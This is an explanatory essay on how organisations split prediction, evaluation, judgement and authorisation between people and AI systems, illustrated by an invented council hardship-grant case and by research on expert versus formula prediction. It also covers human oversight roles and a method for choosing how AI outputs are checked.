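# Where human judgement belongs in AI-supported decisions, and how organisations define good output

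## How AI enters an organisation's decisions

In an AI-supported decision, an artificial intelligence (AI) system supplies a prediction, score, recommendation, draft or provisional outcome. A bank may have such a system recommend whether to lend to a customer, and a council may use one to forecast which residents will need a service. People used to do all of this work themselves but now share it with software, so the organisation has to choose which steps people keep. That choice is hard to discuss if the decision is treated as a single act, because AI has reduced the work in some steps much more than in others.

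### The parts of a decision

An imaginary council decides 12,000 applications for hardship grants a year, or about 48 every working day. An AI system reads each file, recommends grant or refusal and drafts the letter to the applicant. The council still has to decide who or what releases the letter. Under its policy, an applicant must live in the area, have a household income below a fixed limit and face serious hardship because of a cost they could not have planned for. One applicant, Ms Reed, asks for £400 to replace a broken cooker. She lives in the area and her income is under the limit. She also has £600 in the bank, which she says she is keeping for her father's funeral.

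The *evidence* is everything the council holds about her case: the form, the payslips, a bank statement and her note about the funeral. The decision depends heavily on how much of this is kept in the version that people and machines read. Suppose the AI system's summary gives her savings as £600 and leaves out the funeral. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, an essay on what happens to organisations when machine assessment becomes cheap, points out that no later assessment can recover a qualification missing from the material, however well the assessor applies the criterion.

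A *prediction* is an estimate of something unknown. The system might put the chance that Ms Reed is eligible at 70 per cent, or estimate how likely she is to fall behind with her rent if she gets nothing. *Evaluation* means assessing a case or an output against a criterion, such as whether her income is below the limit, or whether the draft letter gives a reason and explains how to appeal. Scoring, ranking and classifying are evaluation in this sense, and software can now do much of it.

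*Judgement* means deciding which considerations matter in a situation, how much weight to give each and what follows from them. In Ms Reed's case, someone has to decide whether the £600 put aside for a funeral counts as money available for a cooker. If it does, she is probably not in serious hardship; otherwise, she probably is. The policy doesn't mention funerals, and a more accurate estimate of her income wouldn't settle the question, though writers on the subject disagree about how much of judgement a good enough prediction could replace.

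*Authorisation* commits the council to act. An officer with the power to award grants may authorise one by signing. A rule can also authorise grants. For example, councillors might resolve that any award under £200 goes out automatically once the applicant meets the written conditions, so nobody signs at the time. The *action* is making the payment and sending the letter.

Hill presents prediction, evaluation, judgement and authorisation as functions, which can overlap in practice. An experienced officer might perform all four in ten minutes without noticing where one ends and the next begins. Separating them is useful because a technology can make one much easier and leave another as hard as before. It also shows how much a recommendation can contain. When the council's system returns "refuse" on Ms Reed's file, that recommendation depends on some treatment of the funeral money, which the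 council has applied even if no person chose it.

### Four roles for the AI system

The council could give its system any of four roles. They differ most clearly in what happens to Ms Reed's application if the officer does nothing.

| Role | What the system does | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends grant or refusal; the officer decides | There is no decision |
| Drafts for approval | Prepares the decision and the letter for sign-off | The letter waits |
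| Acts unless stopped | Sends the letter after, say, two days | The letter goes out |
| Acts alone | Sends the letter at once | The letter has already gone |

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that an influential scale of automation levels overlooks a difference in kind between approval and a veto. The scale places them one step apart: at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to object before the computer goes ahead. A person whose approval the system needs is a necessary cause of every outcome, whereas a person with a veto can at most correct an outcome that would happen without them. For example, if half of a council's grants team is off sick, requiring approval would create a queue and leave applicants waiting for their money, while a veto window would let the system send letters that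 nobody has read.

Even where the system acts alone, people can audit its past decisions or set limits in advance, for instance that it may never refuse a household with children. Baum and Laux count both as forms of correction, but both act on the process, not on the individual case. An audit in March may change how the system treats applicants in April, but it comes too late to affect the letter Ms Reed received in February. An officer who reviews letters in batches before any are sent can still change Ms Reed's result. The length of the delay does not matter as long as the person can step in before the decision takes effect.

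One process often mixes several roles. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm a lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to object. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the technology company Cognizant, describes a similar mix in internal processes run by AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. In some of these processes, people must, for legal, regulatory or ethical reasons, approve the transactions an agent starts. As the company's trust grows, it lets agents complete more transactions themselves and brings in a person only for those flagged by the system, sometimes by a second agent.

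If the council copied this, most applicants would never have a human reader, and the flagging rule would determine which ones did. Hill makes the same point about confidence thresholds, the cut-offs below which software passes a case to a person. Whoever sets these thresholds is assigning decision rights, even though they look like technical settings.

### What "human in the loop" means

Organisations usually describe the person's role in these arrangements as the "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three sources. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to provide feedback for further training.

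The loop in "human in the loop" was once a literal circuit. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) goes back to an early diagram of remotely operated machinery, in which readings travel from sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the moving parts. A person who supervises the machine through that circuit is in a loop. In a grant decision, files go in and letters come out, with no such return path.

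Without the circuit, "human in the loop" can describe very different jobs. One officer at the council might read Ms Reed's file, weigh the funeral money and decide, with the AI recommendation as one input among several. A colleague might skim a finished letter and click "approve". Their manager might watch a chart of weekly refusals and step in when the number jumps. The first is deciding, the second approving and the third monitoring, but all three would satisfy a typical definition quoted by Wilson and colleagues, which requires only "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level". Wilson and colleagues call the indiscriminate use of such language "humanwashing", after greenwashing. Dan Leiva, the founder of an AI advisory firm, says in TechTarget that companies say "human in the loop" the way they say "sign this form", and that no one reads the form.

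More exact vocabularies exist, though they differ slightly. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person is *in* the loop if they approve each decision, *on* the loop if they monitor decisions and intervene in exceptions, and *over* the loop if they set objectives and review overall results. According to the paper, each position has a characteristic weakness: people who approve each decision start rubber-stamping as volume rises, people who monitor become less vigilant over time, and people who review overall results find harm to individuals late.

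Baum and Laux apply a causal test instead. Someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if it runs without them but they can prevent or change the result. The test distinguishes the two officers from their manager but not from each other, because a compulsory sign-off counts as being in the loop however routine it has become.

Telling those two apart depends on where the officer's view of the case comes from. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement independently of the system from people who form it through the system's representation of the case. An officer who knows Ms Reed only from an AI summary is in the second group, and so is a poor independent check on the system, even with full power to overrule it. The same person may also have more than one role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring,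 deciding and intervening, and describes a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides its mistakes and reports a pattern of them to others who oversee the system as a whole.

Wilson and colleagues would drop the "human in the loop" metaphor for deployed decision systems and keep it for systems that learn from human feedback, where there is an actual loop. The phrase may be too popular for that, but organisations that use it in a policy can at least specify what the person's job is and what conditions they need to do it. *Meaningful human involvement* is participation with enough information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. The law requires some of these conditions. AI puts the most pressure on the time available.

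### How widely organisations use AI, and who has time to check it

AI use among businesses is common but far from universal. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 per cent of American businesses were using AI in early May 2026, including 37 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees. Older figures are not comparable because in November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in "any business function" instead of in "producing goods or services". In the European Union, about 20 per cent of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

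These figures count any use of AI, which is much broader than use in decisions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that writing, document analysis and information search were the leading uses of generative AI in workers' tasks, and that 66 per cent of users relied on AI only to augment tasks.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) gives the main results. Of 196 firms, 86 per cent used AI. Among the 105 that answered the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and only 2 per cent reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that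 fewer than 10 per cent were using or planning to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments. These results describe only the firms that took part, in a heavily regulated industry.

Public bodies are also using more AI. US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, and about half of those listed in 2025 were deployed or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Fenning's *AI in Local Government* (2026) reviewed 101 case studies from British councils and found mostly note-taking, transcription and translation, along with some predictive tools. A council whose system recommends grants and refusals would probably be ahead of most other councils.

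AI strains organisations mainly by giving them more to read. It has made plausible text easy to produce, and Hill, drawing on work by Cao and colleagues, describes organisations whose review methods (periodic review, expert sign-off, ad hoc escalation) suit a much smaller volume. Councils also face this pressure from outside, because residents have the same tools. Deborah Evans of Lawyers in Local Government told the Guardian that a complaint to a local authority once ran to about two pages and that most now run to around ten times that, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). Her figures are a practitioner's estimate, but *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) also reports a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints at Newport City Council. Councils get no extra money for reading longer complaints, and they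 have fewer staff to read them. Fenning puts local government employment at the equivalent of 900,000 full-time staff in 2025, down from 1.6 million in 2009.

In an invented but plausible example, the grants team handles 12,000 files a year. Spending thirty minutes on each takes 6,000 hours, roughly the work of four full-time officers, while spending five minutes on each AI draft takes 1,000. An officer can check a letter in five minutes, but can't go through the bank statements and consider circumstances such as a funeral. If officers do that for every file, most of the saving disappears. Fenning found that in real councils, too, careful supervision can cost too much for a use of AI to be practical.

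Software can do part of the checking. Hill hypothesises that if machine evaluation became very cheap, a firm that used to sample a tenth of its transactions could assess them all. He notes that this could increase the demand for human reviewers, because assessing many more transactions may turn up a lot of exceptions, even if they are a small share of the total.

The council can keep its saving only if its officers do not think through every file afresh. Before it sends letters, it must therefore decide where in the process a person has to use judgement, as someone must about Ms Reed's £600, and what standard an output must meet when no one judges it afresh.

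## What human judgement adds to a prediction

If an AI system estimates that an applicant is 70 per cent likely to be eligible for a grant, the council still has to decide whether to pay. That decision depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb built an economic theory on this point in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), and much of the later argument over what AI leaves for people to do starts from it.

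In the textbook theory of choice under uncertainty, a person chooses an action without knowing what will happen, but knows the payoff of each action under each possible outcome. A prediction helps by narrowing down what will happen. In the model used by Agrawal and colleagues, the person does not start out knowing the payoffs and has to work them out, which takes time and effort. Agrawal and colleagues call this work judgement.

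A bank deciding on a card payment would approve it if it knew the payment was legitimate and refuse it if it knew the payment was fraudulent. When it is unsure, it needs to know how much it would lose by refusing a legitimate payment and how much by approving a fraudulent one. Software that estimates the chance of fraud supplies neither figure. The same gap appears in medicine. A program might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. Whether to do a biopsy depends on how much it would help or harm the patient in each case.

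### How one prediction can lead to opposite decisions

The council can wrongly refuse an eligible household or wrongly pay an ineligible one. Suppose it regards the first mistake as five times as bad as the second. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is eligible. Refusing does harm only if the applicant is eligible, so its expected harm is 5 × *p*. Granting does harm only if the applicant is ineligible, so its expected harm is 1 × (1 − *p*). Granting is better when 5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1/6, or about 17 per cent. If the council regards the two mistakes as equally bad, the threshold rises to 1/2.

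An applicant with a predicted chance of 0.3 falls between the two thresholds:

| How bad is a wrongful refusal? | Expected harm of refusing | Expected harm of granting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as bad as a wrongful payment | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 0.7 | Grant |
| Equally bad | 0.3 | 0.7 | Refuse |

Among a hundred such applicants, granting every application would pay about seventy ineligible households, and refusing them all would turn away about thirty eligible ones. Somebody has to decide which kind of mistake is worse. A council that has never discussed this may still have an answer built into its software, because a system that recommends refusal whenever the chance of eligibility is below 50 per cent treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

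The arithmetic works only if the predictions are calibrated, so that about thirty in every hundred applicants with a score of 0.3 are eligible. It also leaves out a third option, asking the applicant for another document. That would take an officer's time and delay the money, but it might move a score of 0.3 close to 0 or 1, where it hardly matters how much worse one mistake is than the other.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better predictions generally make human judgement more valuable, as long as the judgement is not too difficult. Without a prediction, a decision-maker has to treat every case alike and tends to choose a safe default. Once a system can tell different situations apart, it becomes worthwhile to work out the best response to each. For instance, a council that could forecast which applicants would fall behind with their rent would have to decide whether that risk should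 count for more than a broken cooker, a question it could previously ignore.

Ms Reed's case only partly fits this model. Someone has to decide whether her funeral savings count before anyone can estimate the chance that she meets the hardship condition. Organisations therefore need people to decide what a policy requires in situations its writers did not foresee, as well as to judge how serious different mistakes would be.

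### Two reasons for wanting a person

One reason to have an officer decide Ms Reed's case is competence, since the officer may know or see something that the system misses. Another is authority, since the council may need someone answerable to make the decision. An organisation that does not separate these two reasons can end up with an officer who has the right to decide but no useful knowledge of the case, or the reverse.

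The argument from competence runs as follows:

1. Some applications depend on facts or considerations that the system lacks or handles badly.
2. An officer who reads those files will correct more mistakes than they introduce.
3. The council can give officers the time and documents they need to do this.
4. The council should use whichever method produces better decisions at a cost it can afford.
5. An officer should therefore judge those applications.

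The argument from authority has different premises:

1. When the council refuses a grant, it uses public power over someone who may go without heating or hot food.
2. It therefore owes that person an answer from someone who can give reasons, hear a challenge and change the outcome.
3. An AI system cannot answer for a decision in this sense, even if it can write out reasons.
4. Nobody can answer for a decision that they did not make themselves.
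5. An officer should therefore make every decision.

If evidence showed that the system made better decisions than the officers on every type of file, the second premise of the competence argument would be false and the council would have a reason to keep officers out. The same evidence would not affect the authority argument, which does not depend on officers being good at the job.

Another demand seems to draw on both. Ms Reed might ask the council to decide her case on its own facts rather than on what is usually true of people with £600 in the bank. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, calls this individual justice. He finds it in Aristotle, who said that decision-makers should treat like cases alike, but also that nobody can make correct general statements about some things. German lawyers call the idea *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice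 in the particular case.

Binns uses the idea to criticise a family of technical measures known as "individual fairness", which require a model to give similar people similar results. Such a model still generalises, because it treats each person like earlier people who shared the features its designers chose. Any two people with the same features therefore get the same outcome. Binns suggests that a person in the process may serve individual justice better by looking at information the algorithm does not consider and reasoning about mitigating circumstances. He is cautious about this, though, and points readers to a more sceptical assessment.

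Officers generalise too. One who refuses anybody with more than £500 in savings, without reading further, gives Ms Reed no more individual attention than a formula would. Binns was also writing in 2020 about models that take a limited range of inputs, whereas the council's system reads the whole file and could take account of her note about the funeral. Individual justice therefore requires a kind of attention, and whether people or machines are more likely to give it is partly a question about competence. But if Ms Reed claims that she deserves a hearing from another human being however accurate the alternative, her claim is about authority.

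Individual justice can also make decisions inconsistent. If one officer ignores money saved for funerals and another counts it, two people in the same position will receive different answers, even though each officer may have considered the applicant carefully.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have been testing the competence argument for almost a century, though mostly with simple formulas rather than AI. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) begins with a study of 3,000 parolees that the sociologist Burgess published in 1928. Burgess took 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting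 who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every parolee.

Extra information did not necessarily help the experts. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted first-year grades after interviewing each student and seeing test scores, personality inventories and an eight-page record. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high-school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

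When the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the subject in a 1954 book, about twenty studies had compared statistical predictions with those of experts, and the statistical method had equalled or beaten the experts in all of them. Grove and Meehl later collected 136 studies, in areas such as medical diagnosis, job performance and business failure. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the two methods were roughly equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 8. Grove and Meehl counted a difference as clear if it was about as large as the gap between being right 50 per cent and 60 per cent of the time. In most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula was never given more than the experts. The experts' training and experience made little difference to the results.

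*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) puts the average advantage of mechanical methods over experts at about 10 per cent. Experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis. They compared relatively badly when the evidence included interviews, which counts against the view that human insight comes from meeting the applicant.

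These results are strong evidence against the general belief that an experienced person will predict better than a formula. They do not support removing people from the whole process, because the formulas often relied on human observation. One formula combined 30 ratings, some of them highly interpretive, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It correctly classified 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52 per cent for the psychiatric staff. A council could likewise have officers rate parts of a case and use a formula to combine the ratings.

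The studies also cover only questions whose answers someone could check later, such as whether a parolee reoffended. No later event will show whether Ms Reed's funeral money should have counted. The evidence also doesn't automatically apply to every modern AI system. Grove and Meehl define a mechanical method as one that gives precisely reproducible predictions, and a system that recommends a grant one day and a refusal the next for the same file would not meet that definition.

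Meehl described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he broke his leg this morning. You would be right to ignore the formula, because a broken leg is too rare for it to have included, you can verify the injury, and hardly anyone would dispute what it implies. A council officer would have a broken-leg case if the system scored an applicant as almost certainly eligible and the applicant had just rung to say she had moved to another town.

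Ms Reed's funeral is different because two sensible officers could know all about it and still disagree over whether it changes the result. Someone has to make a decision about the policy rather than correct a forecast.

People too often think they have found a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overriding the system. When the decision is yes or no, each override either fixes a mistake or creates one, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Suppose the system is right about 90 of 100 applicants and officers override 20 of its recommendations. If they fix 8 mistakes and introduce 12, accuracy drops to 86 per cent, even though the officers can truthfully point to eight decisions they corrected. The relative harm of each kind of mistake also matters. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, officers who turn refusals into grants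 do more good than harm if they are right more than one time in six.

Whether an officer's sense that "something is off" deserves weight depends on how the officer acquired it. Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitive skill of firefighters and other experts, agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The cues people can see must be regularly related to what happens next, and people must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those relationships. A person's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

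Grants officers probably meet these conditions for some tasks and not for others. An officer who has handled thousands of payslips, and who hears back when one turns out to be forged, may well have learned to spot a forgery. The same officer rarely finds out what happens to a household after a refusal. Some applicants appeal, but the officer hears nothing more from those who give up, and seldom learns that someone who received a grant did not need it. Experience may therefore increase an officer's confidence about who will cope without help more than it improves the prediction.

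### Whether judgement stays human

The theory that judgement remains valuable as the price of prediction falls assumes that only humans can judge. Agrawal and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, on the ground that AI then had no way to work out what people value. They accept, however, that people can encode their judgement in a machine once they know the best action for a given situation. They speculate that machines will handle common cases, where people have already worked out what to do, and very rare ones, where nobody knows enough to improve on a default, leaving people with the cases in between.

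More recent evidence casts doubt on the assumption itself. Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results, and many would regard it as a good example of expert judgement. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the parts of taste that concern experiments. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing the data on which to train a language model. The AI system under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and a separate coding agent, the same in every test, did the programming. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one specialised chip. At least two experts attempted each task, and the comparison used the best human attempt at each one.

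The score is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a result and the AI needed 10, the AI was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

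This result challenges the view that only humans can choose well. In the terms of the economic theory, however, the people who wrote the tasks had already done much of the judging, because they chose the problem and supplied a scoring function that made the payoffs known. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring function from two other Claude models on four tasks. The models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts were never tested without the scoring function. In almost every run, the models tried, with some success, to work out the payoffs by building their own test based on a guess about what the hidden score rewarded.

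When models have more freedom to decide what is worth doing, their advantage is harder to see. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent research papers and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, then rank their proposals. A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors assessed the results. The auditors and the AI judges of novelty rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. A model's top choice matched the auditors' favourite 38 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from a random pick, but there was no evidence that it did better than the experiment the model had written down first. The comparison included no human researchers, so it doesn't show whether people would have ranked the experiments better.

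*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with people using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent agreement between humans and 50 per cent expected by chance. The test treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would be marked wrong when it disagreed with them. That limitation is hard to avoid when no later result can show who was right, and the council would face it too if it tested its system on cases like Ms Reed's.

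Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that a model produces "competent-looking judgment" at almost no cost per item when it ranks job applications, writes a peer review or certifies a compliance report. He therefore thinks the familiar economic account, in which a model supplies a raw prediction and a human judges it, is already out of date. In his view, the things that used to come with such work become scarce: evidence that someone has checked it, the social authority to treat it as binding, a reliable record of where it came from, and a community's willingness to accept delegated thinking. He considers courts, universities and licensing bodies especially exposed because judgement is what they produce.

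Readers could once treat an assessment that looked careful and well argued as a sign that its writer was competent. Lovén argues that AI has made that appearance much easier to produce without making the assessment easier to check to the same degree. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026), which applies the same argument to science, accepts that what the models produce is "not yet reliable judgment". It adds that, in the economists' terms, a model drafting a review is predicting what a competent judge would conclude.

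That description also fits the council's system. It might learn from past files that experienced officers usually disregard money saved for a funeral, and so predict that they would disregard Ms Reed's. This would be good enough for many purposes and would save many people a wait. But the prediction is only as good as the officers' decisions. If they had been too harsh, even a perfect prediction would repeat that harshness, and if they had never faced the question, the system would have no relevant decisions to learn from.

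Hill objects to calling any of this abundant judgement and prefers "machine evaluation", because applying criteria easily is not the same as determining which criteria are right. Software can check thousands of investments against a minimum rate of return, but people in the organisation may still disagree about whether the rate of return is what matters. The council's system could check all 12,000 files against a £500 savings limit without error, and the limit might still be a poor test of hardship.

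Part of this dispute is about words, and Hill does not claim that "judgement" has only one proper meaning. His reply on the substance is sound but limited. He shows that making evaluation easy does not supply good criteria, but this doesn't rule out a machine finding them, and he allows that automated systems may set or adapt some of them. The council could ask an AI system to propose a fairer savings test and might well get a better one than its officers would have written, but it would still need someone with the right to adopt the test.

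Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, expect people's contribution to shift towards specifying work, checking it and overseeing the systems that do it. They add that this shift is barely visible so far in data about actual jobs. The evidence for any permanent human advantage in competence is weak, so an organisation that relies on such an advantage will have to keep testing whether it still holds.

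### Approving a class of cases in advance

The argument from authority does not have this problem, since it would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. But it depends on the doubtful premise that nobody can answer for a decision they did not make.

Suppose councillors vote that the council will pay up to £500 for a cooker, fridge or bed to any applicant who lives in the area, has an income below the limit and has less than £200 in savings. The system checks these conditions and sends the letters without an officer looking at any of the files. A resident who thinks the rule is foolish can still question the councillors who voted for it, and they can defend or change it. A named manager can answer for whether the system applies the rule correctly.

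Someone must be answerable for every outcome, but that person need not decide every case, so the authority argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one it is usually used to defend. For example, councillors could choose between a threshold of 1/6 and one of 1/2 once, in public, and their choice would affect more households than any officer's decision on a single file.

This works only if the councillors can know what they are approving. Their resolution replaces "serious hardship" with conditions a system can check against documents. By writing those conditions, they have judged that a household with under £200 and no working cooker is in serious hardship. If they had resolved to pay "anyone in serious hardship" automatically, the system would have had to interpret the phrase in each case, and the councillors would be nominally responsible for thousands of judgements they had never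 considered.

Refusals are harder to approve in advance than grants. When a rule for paying grants is too generous, the council that wrote it bears most of the cost. A rule that refused everyone with more than £500 in savings would turn Ms Reed away before anybody had heard about the funeral, and she had no part in writing it. Her claim to have the council consider her own circumstances is strongest when a rule would refuse her. A council that wanted such a rule could let applicants take their case to an officer, but the officer would need to see the full file and be able to change the result.

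The professions face a similar difficulty. Lovén observes that only a licensed doctor may prescribe, even if a model did much of the diagnosis, and that licensing rules provide no way to specify what the licence certifies in that case. One remedy he suggests is a credential that makes its holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign. Patients would then know whom to hold responsible, but not whether the doctor had understood the diagnosis, so the doctor's professional authority would no longer guarantee competence.

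Ms Reed has £600 in the bank, so she falls outside the councillors' resolution and her file goes to an officer. If the officer decides that money saved for a parent's funeral doesn't count and awards her the £400, the manager could leave the written conditions unchanged or add this exemption so that the system applies it to everyone in her position. Adding it would be consistent and cheap, and Agrawal and colleagues imagine human judgement passing into machines this way. But if someone then applies who has saved £600 for a daughter's wedding, an officer has to decide whether that is similar enough to a funeral for the money to be exempt too.

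## Choosing which decisions need a person

An application from someone saving for a wedding needs an officer's thought, but other work on the same file does not, such as checking whether the applicant attached a bank statement. The council therefore has to sort its work before deciding where officers should spend their time.

### Reasons for involving a person

Organisations often start with severity, which is how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly refusing a family a cooker does more harm than sending them a clumsy letter. Severity is a good reason to put more resources into getting a decision right, but adding a human reviewer may not be the best use of those resources. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that simply adding a person to an automated process does not ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability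 for the system's decisions.

Reversibility matters because a mistake that someone can undo usually does less harm. The council can pay Ms Reed after an appeal, but she will still have spent weeks without hot meals. A decision that is reversible in principle may also never be reversed, because somebody has to notice the mistake and complain.

Some decisions involve contested values, such as whether Ms Reed's funeral savings should count. Somebody with the authority to decide has to settle the question, though perhaps only once for everyone in her position.

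A person can also help when the file lacks important information that they can find out. An officer may learn it by phoning the applicant, for example, but software can request a missing payslip.

A system's past results are a poor guide to how it will handle novel cases. A system that has dealt well with applications about broken cookers may still deal badly with the first applications after a flood. It may also fail to detect that a case is unusual, so the council can't rely on it alone to pass such cases to an officer.

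The need for a person also depends on whether someone can write the requirement as a test. "Household income is below the limit" is nearly a test already, but "faces serious hardship" is not. Finally, somebody must answer for the result, and the law or an organisation's own rules may require a person to make the decision, even if software could make it well.

These criteria often conflict. Paying £400 into the wrong bank account is a serious mistake, and the council may never recover the money. But software can compare the account number with a confirmed record on every payment, while a tired officer may well miss two swapped digits. Little depends on the tone of a routine letter, but no good test for it exists, so reading a sample of letters is probably enough. An organisation that sorted by severity alone would have officers checking account numbers. It makes more sense to base the amount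 of checking on severity and the kind of checking on the nature of the requirement.

The severity of a case can even be a reason not to wait for a person to decide it. A family without heating in January may be better off with an automatic grant tonight than a carefully considered one next week.

### A procedure for sorting work

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives a step-by-step method for handling these conflicts. The method comes from safety-critical engineering, where a firm must be able to show why it accepted each piece of work. Tan sorts units of work, each small enough that one kind of check suits the whole unit. In a report, for example, the figures might be one unit and the clarity another.

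For each unit, the organisation first writes down what the output must achieve. Where it can, it also approves a precise test for a stated part of that requirement. It then works through these questions and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Does an established tool already do this work, with evidence that it is reliable, and would AI add nothing worthwhile? If so, keep the tool.
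2. Can AI contribute something useful, and may it do so? If not, leave AI out.
3. May an AI output become the finished product? If not, a person produces it and treats anything from the AI as labelled advice.
4. Is there an approved test, and a program that reliably applies it to every output? If so, release the outputs that pass. Tan calls this deterministic checking.
5. Is there an approved test that people can apply only to a sample, and a scoring method calibrated on that sample? If so, release outputs that score well enough. This is statistically calibrated checking, and it works only for cases that recur.
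6. If none of these applies, an authorised person accepts, revises or rejects the AI's draft.

The last step is to confirm that the organisation is ready. If the named reviewer has left, or nobody has tested the checking program, the existing process continues without AI. If the organisation could build a check but hasn't, Tan records it as a target, and a person reviews the draft until the check is built.

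The six arrangements give different kinds of assurance, and Tan declines to rank them. A deterministic check ensures that each released output meets the written test, if the checking program is sound. A calibrated check limits the share of errors among released outputs, but doesn't show that any particular output is right. Human acceptance ensures only that someone with authority released the work. That person may have been wrong, and Tan doesn't claim that they will do better with AI advice than without it.

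Much depends on the third question, which the procedure gives no formula for answering. Whether the council may let an AI output become a refusal depends on how severe the consequences are, whether the values involved are contested, and who must answer to the applicant. Tan leaves these judgements to the organisation, which must record its reasons. Two councils could therefore follow the procedure faithfully and still treat Ms Reed's application differently, but a resident could find out where their reasoning differed.

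### The wing-spar study

Tan tried the procedure on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. Of the 17 units of work, six used established tools, such as the program that calculates stresses. In another six, a person made the judgement with AI advice, and in four, AI wrote a draft that needed a person's acceptance. One unit released AI work through a deterministic check. None used a calibrated check, because a single study has no recurring cases. None fell into the category that excludes AI.

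In the deterministically checked unit, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a computer-aided design (CAD) program to generate the spar's shape. It could not see the checking software or the reference program that an engineer had adopted. Tan had already tested the checker on 32 cases, including deliberately altered versions of the reference program, and it gave the expected result on all of them. If Claude had failed three times, an engineer's program would have had to pass the same checks. Claude's first attempt passed all 23 checks and went into the analysis unchanged. One success is little evidence of how often the model would succeed, but the firm doesn't need to know that here, because a faulty program should fail the checks.

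The checks covered only specified geometric properties. Whether the shape suited the analysis was a separate unit, which Tan judged.

The stress results were harder to trust. Software for this kind of analysis divides the spar into a mesh of small pieces and calculates the stress in each. If a finer mesh gives nearly the same answer, the result has converged and engineers have more reason to trust it. Tan had set a limit of 5 per cent in advance for this change. In the flange, one of the spar's main load-bearing parts, the stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals with the finer mesh, a change of 25.9 per cent of the finer result.

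Even the higher figure was only about half of the 469 megapascals at which the metal would begin to yield, so the spar appeared to have ample strength. But the rule required a converged figure, so the software did not pass any of the four stress criteria. They went to an engineer for judgement, who in this study was Tan. The buckling results did converge, and the software passed them because the lowest was 4.8 times the applied load, well above the required 1.5.

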